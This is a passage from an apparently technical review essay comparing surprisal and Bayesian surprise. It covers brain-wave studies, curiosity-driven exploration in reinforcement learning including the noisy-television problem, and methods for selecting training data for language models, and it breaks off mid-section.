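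Gómez and colleagues did not find such a clear division. In their task, an arrow indicated where a sound would come from and was right on 50%, 68% or 86% of trials, depending on the block. They estimated each participant's expectations from reaction times and calculated one surprise value per trial, which they call Bayesian surprise. This value correlated with the voltage during both the P3a and the P3b.

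This does not refute Kolossa's result, because Gómez and colleagues did not test surprisal as a competing explanation. Each wave may have followed surprisal, which tends to be high on the same trials. The waves also overlap on the scalp, and the signal during the P3a period seemed to mix both waves.

Comparing the blocks doesn't show whether the P3b reflects surprisal or Bayesian surprise either. The P3b was larger when the arrow was wrong, and this difference grew as the arrow became more reliable. Surprisal could explain this result, since the surprisal of a wrong arrow rises from 1 bit in the 50% block to 2.8 bits in the 86% block. But Bayesian surprise could explain it too. For somebody who has seen the same number of trials in each block, the Bayesian surprise of a wrong arrow is about six times as large in the 86% block as in the 50% block. Gómez and colleagues interpret the larger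 P3b as a sign that people revise their trust in the arrow.

### What does the participant believe?

All these analyses require a guess about which hypotheses the participant is considering. Suppose she hears two tones in the order ABABABAB and then another B. If she is learning only how often each tone occurs, this B is unremarkable, because half the tones so far were Bs. But if she is learning which tone follows which, it breaks the pattern, because A had followed every earlier B. The values below are for the last tone, with uniform priors.

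| What she is learning | Surprisal of the last B | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each tone occurs | 1 bit | 0.07 bits |
| Which tone follows which | 2.32 bits | 0.47 bits |

Changing the assumed model more than doubles the surprisal and multiplies the Bayesian surprise by nearly seven. When a brain signal seems to match one measure better than the other, the reason may therefore be that one of the models fits the signal better.

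*Variation in Event-Related Potentials by State Transitions* found that surprisal explained both parts of the P300, but under different models. The P3b fitted a model of a learner who tracks how often events occur, and the P3a fitted a model of one who tracks the transitions between them. The two waves might therefore differ in which regularities they reflect, rather than in whether they reflect improbability or changes of belief.

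Gijsen and colleagues compared models of the learner before they compared measures of surprise. In their experiment with pulses at the wrist, a model that tracked transitions fitted best. Confidence-corrected surprise explained the signal from about 70 milliseconds after a pulse, and Bayesian surprise had a weaker effect between 140 and 180 milliseconds. This order makes sense, because only Bayesian surprise requires the posterior. But the Bayesian surprise effect came well before the usual time of the P3a.

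*Physical but not virtual presence of others potentiates implicit and explicit learning*, a study of people learning tones, found correlations with Bayesian surprise in three periods, centered on about 190, 310 and 450 milliseconds. Therefore, no single brain wave can be the signature of Bayesian surprise in every task.

### Words and stories

Language researchers face a similar choice over the *N400*, a negative wave about 400 milliseconds after a word. Gómez and colleagues relate its size to the word's predictability, which suggests surprisal. But they also describe it as the retrieval of features of meaning that the context had not already activated, which is closer to a change in represented meaning.

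In *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023), Kumar and colleagues asked people listening to three stories to mark where one event ended and another began. They used the language model GPT-2 to forecast the next word at each point. People tended to mark boundaries where the forecast changed sharply, as measured by relative entropy, but surprisal did not predict the boundaries.

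What Kumar and colleagues call Bayesian surprise compares successive forecasts, each for a different word, rather than beliefs about what is happening in the story. After "once upon a", a language model gives "time" a probability close to 1. The surprisal of "time" is therefore close to zero, but the model's forecast for the following word is completely different. Ordinary Bayesian surprise would also be close to zero, because such a predictable word could hardly change an observer's beliefs. The result is good evidence that changes in forecasts help to predict boundaries, but weaker evidence that listeners mark a boundary when they revise their beliefs about the story.

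*Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing* measured a belief more directly. People watched clips of basketball games, and the researchers defined surprise as a change in the viewer's belief about which team would win. Larger changes were associated with event boundaries and wider pupils. O'Reilly and colleagues, by contrast, had found relatively smaller pupils when forecasts changed, after controlling for surprisal. But in basketball, a play that greatly changes a team's chances is usually improbable, so the wider pupils may have been a response to its improbability.

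## Does Bayesian surprise keep an exploring agent away from noise?

An agent rewarded for changes in its beliefs should eventually stop watching a noisy television, because it soon has nothing more to learn from it. One rewarded for surprisal can keep watching forever. Experiments with simulated agents broadly support this, but practical methods only approximate Bayesian surprise, and agents using most of these methods still spend some time on noise. People also spend time on random outcomes, even when they have nothing to gain.

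### Rewards for curiosity

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward might be points in a video game, or +1 for reaching the exit of a maze. Agents usually start by acting at random. This works badly when rewards are rare, because an agent that has never reached the exit can't tell good actions from bad ones. Researchers therefore add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent calculates from its own observations:

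total reward = reward from the task + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how strongly the agent explores. Many intrinsic rewards depend on a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action.

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to reward it when the forecast is wrong, so that it goes where it still has something to learn. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this was the original form of artificial curiosity, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991.

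Prediction error is closely related to surprisal. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, defined their reward as the surprisal of the next observation and calculated it as a squared error. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean f and a fixed variance σ², then

−ln p(x) = (x − f)² / (2σ²) + a constant

With a fixed variance, the constant and the factor 1/(2σ²) are the same for every observation, so squared error ranks observations in the same order as surprisal.

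Suppose that a pixel is 0 or 1 at random. The best forecast is 1/2, which is always wrong by 1/2, so the squared error is 1/4 on every frame, even the millionth. In a corridor that never changes, the error falls to zero once the network has learned what the corridor looks like. The agent therefore gets more reward from watching static than from walking down the corridor, which is known as the *noisy-television problem*.

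### A television in a maze

Prediction error can work well when there is no noise. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments without a score or any other task reward. In 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network represented the screen, the agents collected more points than a random agent. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to put rewards where players will find something new.

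Noise caused no trouble in these games, so Burda and colleagues built a test for it. An agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, the room farthest away. It never found the goal with this reward alone, but typically learned to reach it every time once a prediction-error reward was added. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

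One version of the agent predicted only the features of the image that helped to identify its own actions. This should protect the agent from noise it can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. It fails when the agent has a TV remote, because the agent's actions then change the picture.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a paper on designing extra rewards, describes watching the television as *reward hacking*. The agent collects the reward its designers specified without the benefit they intended, because watching does not increase the value of its information.

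### From prediction error to learning progress

Schmidhuber had already proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward the agent when its prediction error falls:

learning progress = error before an update − error after it

When the agent watches static, its squared error per pixel is 1/4 both before and after the update, so its average reward is zero. The reward is also zero for things the agent already predicts perfectly. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes the Playground Experiment, in which a robot used this principle to choose its movements. The robot preferred movements that most improved its predictions of their effects.

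*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared Schmidhuber's two rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell showed the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In half of the grid, the agent could learn to predict the picture from its position. In the other half, every visit produced a new random picture. If the error is the square root of the summed squared pixel errors, a network that forecasts 1/2 for every pixel has an error of √(200 × 1/4) ≈ 7.07.

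After 35,000 steps, the agent with the prediction-error reward had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half, so it had learned practically nothing there. The agent with the learning-progress reward had an error of 2.94. The grid is an extreme case because half of it is pure noise, but it shows that a noisy television can prevent almost all learning.

Learning progress measures how much forecasts improve, not how much beliefs change. In 1995, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed rewarding information gain directly. In a small world, an agent can calculate this gain by keeping a table of transition probabilities and updating it exactly.

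Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that lights a lamp 50% of the time and another that lights it 95% of the time. After 100 presses of each, another press gives an average of 1 bit of surprisal for the first button and 0.29 bits for the second, so an agent rewarded for surprisal would keep pressing the first. Another press of either button gives about 0.007 bits of Bayesian surprise, so an agent rewarded for changes in belief would have little reason to press either.

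### How VIME works

A neural network has too many weights for an exact update. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, used a variational approximation instead. The name stands for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration. The method works as follows:

1. The agent's forecasting network stores a normal distribution for each weight, with a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single value. Together, these distributions represent the agent's beliefs about how the world works.
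2. The agent acts, observes what happens, and stores the transition in memory.
3. VIME calculates how the distributions would change if the agent updated them on that transition alone. To save time, it takes a single optimization step instead of retraining the network.
4. VIME calculates the relative entropy of the updated distributions from the old ones. It divides this by a typical value from recent experience, multiplies it by a constant η, and adds it to the task reward.
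5. After a batch of transitions, usually 5,000, VIME retrains the network on random samples from memory. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then uses the total rewards to adjust the agent's behavior.

For the means of the weights, the relative entropy in step 4 is approximately

½ λ² Σ σᵢ² gᵢ², summing over the weights

where λ is the size of the optimization step, σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i, and gᵢ is the slope of the objective with respect to the mean of that weight. An observation that the network predicts badly tends to produce steep slopes, so static keeps g² high. The reward fades only because σ² shrinks as the network becomes more certain. VIME's resistance to noise therefore depends on how well it estimates its own uncertainty.

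Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with rare rewards. A car had to escape from a valley, a cart had to swing a pole upright, and a "cheetah" had to run a certain distance. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goals, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly. Agents using VIME reached the goals in most runs. VIME helped less on tasks that needed little exploration, such as balancing a pole that was already upright.

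None of these tasks contained anything like a noisy television, so the results show that rewarding changes in belief helps exploration but not that it protects against noise. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes a later comparison of VIME with a simpler method that counts how often the agent has visited similar situations. Counting did about as well as VIME on the car task, worse on the cheetah task, and better on a task in which a swimming robot gathered objects.

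VIME is also mathematically related to learning progress. A later version of Schmidhuber's reward measures how much an update improves the agent's compression of its whole history. Houthooft and colleagues showed that, if the agent's beliefs are exact, this improvement equals KL(old beliefs‖new beliefs), which is Bayesian surprise with the prior first. They tried both orders and found no significant difference, as expected when each update is small.

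### Ensembles and latent variables

VIME has to calculate an update for every transition, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. A common alternative, *ensemble disagreement*, trains several forecasting networks and rewards the agent for going where their forecasts differ. When the agent faces static, every network eventually learns to forecast 1/2 for each pixel, so the forecasts match and the reward disappears.

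Disagreement replaces Bayesian surprise with an estimate of *expected* information gain. The agent can calculate this estimate before acting, whereas VIME's reward depends on what the agent observes afterward.

Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, used a single network and changed what the beliefs are about. Their network summarizes the next observation in a short list of numbers z, called a *latent variable*. It makes two estimates of z, one from the current situation and the action, and another that also uses the next observation. The reward is the relative entropy of the second estimate from the first:

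KL(q(z | situation, action, next observation) ‖ p(z | situation, action))

The calculation is fast because it doesn't update any weights. But z describes what happened on this occasion, not how the world generally works, so the reward no longer measures a change in the agent's lasting beliefs.

Mazzaglia and colleagues compared these methods on two versions of the car task with a one-pixel "television". The agent had an extra action, the remote control, that set an additional number to a random value. In one version, the car froze while the agent used the remote control. In the other, the car kept rolling without power. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited.

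| Reward | Coverage without noise | With noise, car frozen | With noise, car rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| VIME | 90% | 69% | 84% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 69% | 77% |
| Prediction error | 92% | 29% | 17% |
| Random network distillation | 67% | 31% | 28% |
| None (random actions) | 15% | 12% | 13% |

*Random network distillation* rewards an agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly chosen network, so it mainly measures how unfamiliar an observation is. The figures are averages over eight runs.

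Without noise, agents using prediction error explored as widely as agents using the three methods based on changes of belief. With noise, they covered less than a third of the bins, while the other agents covered more than two thirds. This is good evidence that measures related to Bayesian surprise resist noise better than surprisal does, at least for a very simple television. The three methods still lost some coverage, because an agent has to watch noise for a while before it can learn that it is noise.

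### Where the protection fails

Bayesian surprise keeps an agent away from noise only if the agent's hypotheses allow for noise. If every hypothesis predicts each observation with certainty, Bayesian surprise equals surprisal, even for static. The agent then keeps earning reward for watching static as long as its remaining hypotheses disagree about the next pixel.

Latent Bayesian surprise carries a similar risk. In another test by Mazzaglia and colleagues, an image of a 1 was always followed by an image of a digit from 2 to 9, chosen at random. If z recorded which of the eight digits appeared, and all eight were equally likely, the reward would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits every time. Training penalizes the network for storing such details in z but doesn't guarantee that it will leave them out. In this test, though, the reward for the random digits fell to about the same level as the reward for a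 predictable image. The same happened with ensemble disagreement, but with prediction error and random network distillation, the reward for the random digits stayed higher.

The problem is less extreme when the agent's model allows for noise but underestimates it. Suppose an agent assumes that a thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C, when the true figure is 10 °C. After N readings, the Bayesian surprise of the next one averages about 100/(2N) nats, compared with 1/(2N) if the assumption were correct. The agent's reward therefore takes 100 times as many readings to fall to any given level. After 1,000 readings, it is still 0.05 nats per reading, as much as an accurately modeled thermometer gives after 10.

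If the agent never becomes more certain, the reward does not fade. This happens with a forgetting factor, and can also happen with a network that keeps changing its weights by the same fraction of each error. Burda and colleagues point out that even a predictable process can look like noise to an agent that has a poor learning algorithm, has too simple a model, or can't see everything that matters.

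VIME's scaling in step 4 also weakens the protection against noise. VIME divides each relative entropy by a typical recent value, so the reward for a typical transition stays close to η no matter how little the agent has left to learn. Relative entropy grows with the square of the shift in the weights, so if static still moves the weights twice as far as anything else does, its reward is about four times as large, even when both shifts are tiny.

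Finally, an agent can learn useless things. For example, it might face a wall of 10,000 tiles, each permanently black or white at random, beside a door that may or may not lead to the exit. An agent with a separate hypothesis for each tile could get 10,000 bits of Bayesian surprise from the wall, but at most a few bits from the door. The wall isn't noise, because the agent can memorize it. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a similar trap for one exploration reward. An agent with that reward wouldn't get stuck watching a television that flipped among a few preset images, but it could watch forever if the television kept showing new ones. Adding the task reward helps only if β is well chosen. In VIME's tests, agents explored at the expense of the task when η was too high, and η had no effect when it was too low.

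### Recent methods

*MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to balance the two rewards. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already give agents a bonus for varying their actions at random. MaxInfoRL adds a bonus for information gain and automatically adjusts the weight of that bonus so that the agent gains at least as much information as a slowly updated copy of itself would.

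The bonus comes from an ensemble. If an agent's belief about a quantity is normally distributed with variance V, and it measures the quantity with noise of variance σ², the expected information gain is

½ ln(1 + V/σ²)

MaxInfoRL uses this expression without the factor of ½. It takes the ensemble's disagreement as V, assumes that σ² is the same everywhere, and sums the results over all the quantities the agent predicts. If V and σ² are both 1, the original expression gives 0.35 nats. But if the true noise variance at some place is 100, the correct value there is 0.005 nats, so the agent overestimates the gain by a factor of about 70 until the networks' predictions converge.

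MaxInfoRL had the best average performance on a set of simulated robot tasks, including teaching a humanoid to stand, walk and run from camera images. It learned to swing up a pendulum within 10,000 steps, even when large movements carried a penalty. The main experiments had no noisy television, so they are evidence for directed exploration in general. The method takes more computing time because it trains the ensemble.

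*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) returned to learning progress. Its method, *Learning Progress Monitoring*, uses one network to predict observations and a second to estimate the first network's error before its latest update. The reward is this expected earlier error minus the actual current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The earlier error is estimated because a single measured error could be high or low by chance.

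Hou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't prove this. One transition can have a higher reward than another but a lower information gain.

They tested the method on a version of the car task in which the car froze while the agent watched noise. The table includes the approach from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, which estimates how noisy each observation should be and subtracts that estimate from the squared error. Bayesian surprise is similarly surprisal minus the inaccuracy term.

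| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 77% | 67% | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% | 38% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% | 60% |
| Prediction error | 91% | 13% | 86% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage to noise, but it also explored less than the ensemble when there was no noise. Its lead of 6 percentage points with noise could easily be due to chance, because each method had only five runs and its own results varied by about ±15 points. The large drop for prediction error agrees with Mazzaglia and colleagues' findings.

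The new method also did well in more complex environments. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, it reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when one action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, more than any other method tested in either case. Without noise, a method that rewards dissimilarity from earlier observations reached the most places, 1,276. In Atari games, adding noise changed the new method's average score by less than 5%. In Space Invaders, the rival that scored highest without noise lost its entire score when noise was added. These results suggest that an agent doesn't need an explicit posterior to avoid noise, as long as its reward depends on improvement.

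### People and random outcomes

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a version of the noisy television as a task for people. Participants moved through a network of images by clicking one of three disks below each image. A path of six images led to a goal, and wrong turns led back toward the start. At the fourth image, one disk led to a random image from a group of 50 others. From there, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random image in the group.

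Participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. The researchers arranged the network so that everybody would in practice find only one goal. Participants whose goal was worth 2 francs had a reason to keep looking for a better one, while those whose goal was worth 4 francs did not.

In their first search, the 57 people in the analysis learned to avoid the wrong turns but spent more and more of their time among the random images. Those who had found the 2-franc goal spent the most time among these images in later searches, and searched about as long in the fifth round as in the second. Even some who had found the 4-franc goal returned to the random images. Most participants seem to have known the way to the goal, because at least 75% correctly drew each link along the path when the researchers asked them for a map afterward.

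Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted reinforcement-learning models with different intrinsic rewards to people's choices. *Novelty* was the negative logarithm of how often the person had seen an image, regardless of what came before it. *Surprise* was the surprisal of the transition from the previous image, given the disk the person had clicked. *Information gain* was the relative entropy between the old and new transition forecasts, with the old forecasts as the first argument, so it was a form of postdictive surprise.

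The three rewards predict different behavior. Once a person knows that a disk leads to any of the 50 images with equal probability, each such transition has a surprisal of log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits, and this never falls. Information gain falls as the person learns the probabilities. Novelty stays relatively high because visits are spread over so many images. After 200 moves, for example, a person may have seen the fourth image on the path 20 times, giving it a novelty of 3.3 bits, and each random image only twice, giving it a novelty of 6.6 bits.

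Novelty explained the choices best for most participants, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual choices in the last round, compared with 33% for guessing. The models have up to 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as summaries of the data, not as established accounts of how people think. An earlier paper from the same group, *Novelty is not surprise*, tested people in a network without random transitions and also found that novelty explained their exploration better than surprise or uncertainty did.

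This result may not extend to watching gray static, because the participants were choosing to see another picture, which the researchers compare to changing channels or scrolling through social media. The researchers also tested information gain only for beliefs about which image follows which. Somebody who had found the 2-franc goal may have wondered whether a better one was hidden among the random images, and 50 unsuccessful clicks would not rule that out. She could still have been looking for information, but about different hypotheses. This doesn't explain why people who had already found the 4-franc goal went back to the random images.

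The result may also depend on the task. Hou and colleagues based their method on a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore. *Novelty is not surprise* points out that looking for unfamiliar places is a natural way to find a hidden reward, but people who had to draw an accurate map might do better to explore what they were most uncertain about.

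## Can Bayesian surprise choose what a model is trained on?

In principle, Bayesian surprise could pick out the examples a model would learn the most from. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model with billions of weights, so researchers estimate the learnable part of an example's loss with methods that need less computation. Several of these methods measure whether an example helps the model predict other data, rather than how much it changes the model.

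### Training loss is surprisal

A language model processes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its training loss on a token is −log p(token | preceding text), the token's surprisal. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss.

A model has little left to learn from tokens it already predicts well, which is a reason to train mostly on examples with high loss. But typos, wrong labels and random strings also have high loss. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, found that methods favoring high-loss examples get worse when the data are noisy or corrupted. *Autolearn* (2026) describes a system that flags passages with high average surprisal for a model to learn. It needs a separate consistency check because new and corrupt content can both be flagged.

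Suppose a model has to predict the last digit of the year a certain bridge opened and the last digit of a winning lottery number. It gives every digit a probability of 1/10 in both cases, so its loss is 3.32 bits on each. The bridge's date shows which of ten hypotheses is true, so the Bayesian surprise is 3.32 bits, and the model can predict the date next time. The lottery digit has a Bayesian surprise of zero because the model already treats each draw as random, and the model's loss on next week's digit will again be 3.32 bits.

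### BALD and disagreement between hypotheses

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to choose which examples to have labeled. A hospital might have 10,000 unlabeled X-rays and enough money for a radiologist to label 100. The best X-ray to label next is the one with the highest expected information gain about the model's parameters. Calculating this directly requires a new posterior for each possible label of each X-ray, or 20,000 posteriors if there are two possible diagnoses.

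Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by using the formula H(X) − H(X|Θ), which requires only the current posterior:

BALD score = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the forecasts under each hypothesis

The BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) score is high when the hypotheses give confident forecasts that contradict one another. For the bridge, each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a different digit, so the score is 3.32 − 0 = 3.32 bits. For the lottery, every hypothesis gives the same uncertain forecast, so the score is 3.32 − 3.32 = 0 bits.

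The posterior is hard to obtain. For a model with 7 billion weights, a separate normal distribution for each weight takes 14 billion numbers, and including all the correlations would take about 2.5 × 10^19. *Distilling What Matters* (2026), which concerns training one language model to imitate another, uses a substitute that takes less computation. It runs the same network several times with random parts switched off and treats each run as a hypothesis.

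*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) showed that such estimates can miss errors shared by every model in an ensemble. If all the models are too small to learn long division, they may make the same vague forecast. BALD then gives a long division example a score near zero, although a larger model could learn a lot from it. In one family of language models, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement between models by about 31% and their shared error by about 42%. Disagreement therefore captures a growing but always incomplete share of what larger models have yet to learn.

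Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models disagree less when they share more of their training, so ensembles that save computation by branching from a single trained model understate the uncertainty. Estimates made by switching off parts of one network probably have a similar weakness.

BALD has two other limitations for choosing training text. It ignores the label, as it must in the X-ray example, but this wastes information when the next token is already in the data. It also counts information about any parameter, even if the parameter doesn't affect predictions anyone cares about. Houlsby and colleagues chose this because the eventual task may be unknown. They also gave a version that counts only information about selected parameters, but it would be hard to apply to a language model because its weights are not sorted by topic.

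### RHO-LOSS and held-out data

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, started from the predictions they wanted to improve. They set aside some *held-out data* and looked for the training example that would most improve the model's predictions of it. Trying out every example would take too long, but Bayes' theorem gives another way to calculate the improvement:

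log p(held-out data | example) − log p(held-out data) = log p(example | held-out data) − log p(example)

All four probabilities also depend on the data the model has already seen. The equation means that an example helps to predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help to predict the example. The right-hand side is the model's current loss on the example minus the loss it would have after also learning the held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues approximate this difference as follows, and call the method RHO-LOSS, for "reducible holdout loss":

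1. Train a small *reference model* on the held-out data.
2. Record the reference model's loss on every training example.
3. At each training step, draw a large random batch and calculate the main model's loss on each example.
4. Subtract the reference model's loss, and train on the tenth of the batch with the largest differences.

Like Bayesian surprise, this score is surprisal minus a part that the model can't learn. If the held-out data are enough to identify the true hypothesis θ*, the score is

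log [p(x|θ*) / p(x)] = log [p(θ*|x) / p(θ*)]

which is the number of wows by which belief in the truth grows. Bayesian surprise is the average of this quantity under the posterior, whereas RHO-LOSS treats the reference model as the truth, so its score can be negative. In the first coin example, heads would score 0.415 bits if the reference model knew that the coin had two heads, and −0.585 bits if it knew that the coin was fair.

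The table compares the measures on four examples. We assume that the reference model has learned the first bridge's date and gives the correct digit a probability of 0.991 and each other digit 0.001. The main model treats every date it reads as reliable.

| Example | Loss | Bayesian surprise | BALD | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge's date, printed correctly | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.31 bits |
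| The same date, misprinted | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | −6.64 bits |
| Date of a bridge that the held-out data never mention | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Lottery digit | 3.32 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The misprint changes the main model's beliefs as much as the correct date does, and only RHO-LOSS rejects it. But RHO-LOSS also assigns no value to a true fact that the held-out data don't help predict. That is reasonable if the held-out data represent everything the model will be used for, but a sample of ordinary text will leave out many rare facts. Mindermann and colleagues raise a related concern that the method might neglect data about minority groups.

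*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) describes the score as a measure of information gain, which is accurate for information about the held-out data but not for information about the model's weights.

RHO-LOSS did well on noisy data. In one test, Mindermann and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Final accuracy was 28% when training on the highest-loss images, 85% with random selection and 91% with RHO-LOSS. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million photographs with unreliable labels from the web, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection, averaged over several network designs. Total computation fell by a smaller factor, 2.7, because the main model also has to score the examples it doesn't train on.

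These results did not require an accurate approximation. On handwritten digits, the practical method's ranking of examples had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from the most faithful version the researchers could run. A weak reference model seems good enough because even a strong one can't predict a random label.

### Choosing single tokens with Rho-1

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same subtraction to individual tokens. They first trained a 1.1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 tokens. The loss fell noticeably for only 26% of them. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%. Many of the tokens that stayed difficult were noisy.

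One method trains a reference model on carefully chosen text and calculates each token's *excess loss*, the main model's loss minus the reference model's. The main model still takes the whole text as input but is trained to predict only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss. After training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical text, a 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% on nine sets of math problems, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.2%, compared with 55.8%.

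For RHO-LOSS, Mindermann and colleagues drew their held-out data from the same source as the training data, whereas Lin and colleagues used half a billion tokens of selected and synthetic math text. Their excess loss therefore favors tokens that resemble the chosen text as well as tokens that are learnable. Some of the gain may also come from the chosen text itself, because the ordinarily trained model had no access to it, even indirectly. Lin and colleagues report a smaller average improvement, of up to 3.3%, without high-quality reference data.

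### Does selection work for current language models?

Later results have been less favorable to choosing data by reducible loss. Calculating the loss on an example takes about a third as much computation as a training step on it, so scoring ten examples for each one used takes more than three times as much computation as training on that one. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested RHO-LOSS on language models and counted this extra computation. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) reports that the gains from such methods largely disappeared.

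*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compared ways of choosing tokens when fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4B. On four tests of general ability, the Rho-1 method scored below random selection, which scored below training on every token. On math word problems, for example, the scores were 36.9%, 40.3% and 43.0%. The fine-tuning was meant to improve code writing, so these tests measure its side effects, but they suggest that training toward a narrow reference can damage other skills. *ssToken* (2025) also points to a practical drawback, the need to train a separate reference model on high-quality data for the task.

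Other researchers have returned to information gain about the weights. Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *FisherSFT*, choose sentences for fine-tuning by how much they would narrow the model's uncertainty about its last layer. Even that layer would require a matrix with about 100 million rows and columns. They simplified the calculation until it depended only on the *embedding* x of each token's context, the list of about 1,000 numbers with which the model summarizes the preceding text:

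gain from one more token = log(1 + xᵀV⁻¹x)

V adds up the embeddings already selected, so V⁻¹ is large in directions not yet covered. The formula is a many-dimensional version of MaxInfoRL's ln(1 + V/σ²). If x has length 1 and V starts as the identity matrix, the first token adds 1 bit. An exact repeat then adds 0.58 bits, while a token with an orthogonal embedding adds 1 bit.

This avoids repetition well, and Deb and colleagues report lower prediction errors than with competing methods. But their simplification treats every token as equally noisy. A passage of random characters could score highly if its embeddings were unusual, because the score doesn't depend on whether the model can learn to predict the characters.

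*SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula with gradients in place of embeddings. An example's *gradient* gives the direction and size of the change in weights that training on it would produce. Before adjusting for overlap with other examples, an example is worth log(1 + α‖g‖²), where ‖g‖ is the size of its gradient and α is a constant. Examples with large gradients therefore start with an advantage, although Mindermann and colleagues had found that selecting by gradient size picks out wrong labels. *SPICE* subtracts a penalty when a gradient opposes the average gradient of the examples already chosen. This would catch some errors, but not noise whose gradient is unrelated to the average.

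In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning on the 10% of the data that SPICE selected matched or beat fine-tuning on all of it. But Chang and colleagues note that other methods have also beaten full training with 10% to 20% of the data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing redundant examples, which doesn't require a good measure of information gain.

Fan and Jaggi's own method, DAiSy, instead gives each document a score that is approximately how much one small training step on it would lower the loss on a chosen set of target text. Without the optimizer's adjustments, this score is proportional to the inner product of the document's gradient and the target's gradient. Suppose a model has two weights and the target's gradient is (1, 0).

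| Document's gradient | Size of the change in weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 |

The second document changes the model most but does nothing for the target, and the third makes the target harder to predict.

Ordinary training already calculates a gradient for each document it uses, so DAiSy can score those documents exactly with little extra computation. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the scores of new documents from embeddings computed in advance. This adds about 5.6% to the computation. Fan and Jaggi trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens each, and DAiSy beat random selection and several earlier methods. However, choosing documents that resembled the target worked about as well when there were only two or four times as many candidates as needed. Tracking what the model had learned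 gave an advantage with larger pools of candidates. Both models are small by current standards, so the experiments don't establish how much the method would help a leading model.

Another way to avoid a posterior over billions of weights is to keep one over something simpler. *BOTS* (2025) keeps a posterior over the difficulty of each task and uses it to choose tasks for a language model's reinforcement learning. It updates the posterior from the model's attempts and from results on related tasks, with negligible extra computation. The posterior describes the tasks rather than what the model has learned about the world.

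### Surprise as a memory signal

Some systems use a surprise signal to decide what to remember while they read. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a language model a memory in the form of a small neural network M, whose weights keep changing after training has ended. The model turns each token into a *key* k and a *value* v, and the memory has to recall the value when given the key. Its loss is the squared error

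ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

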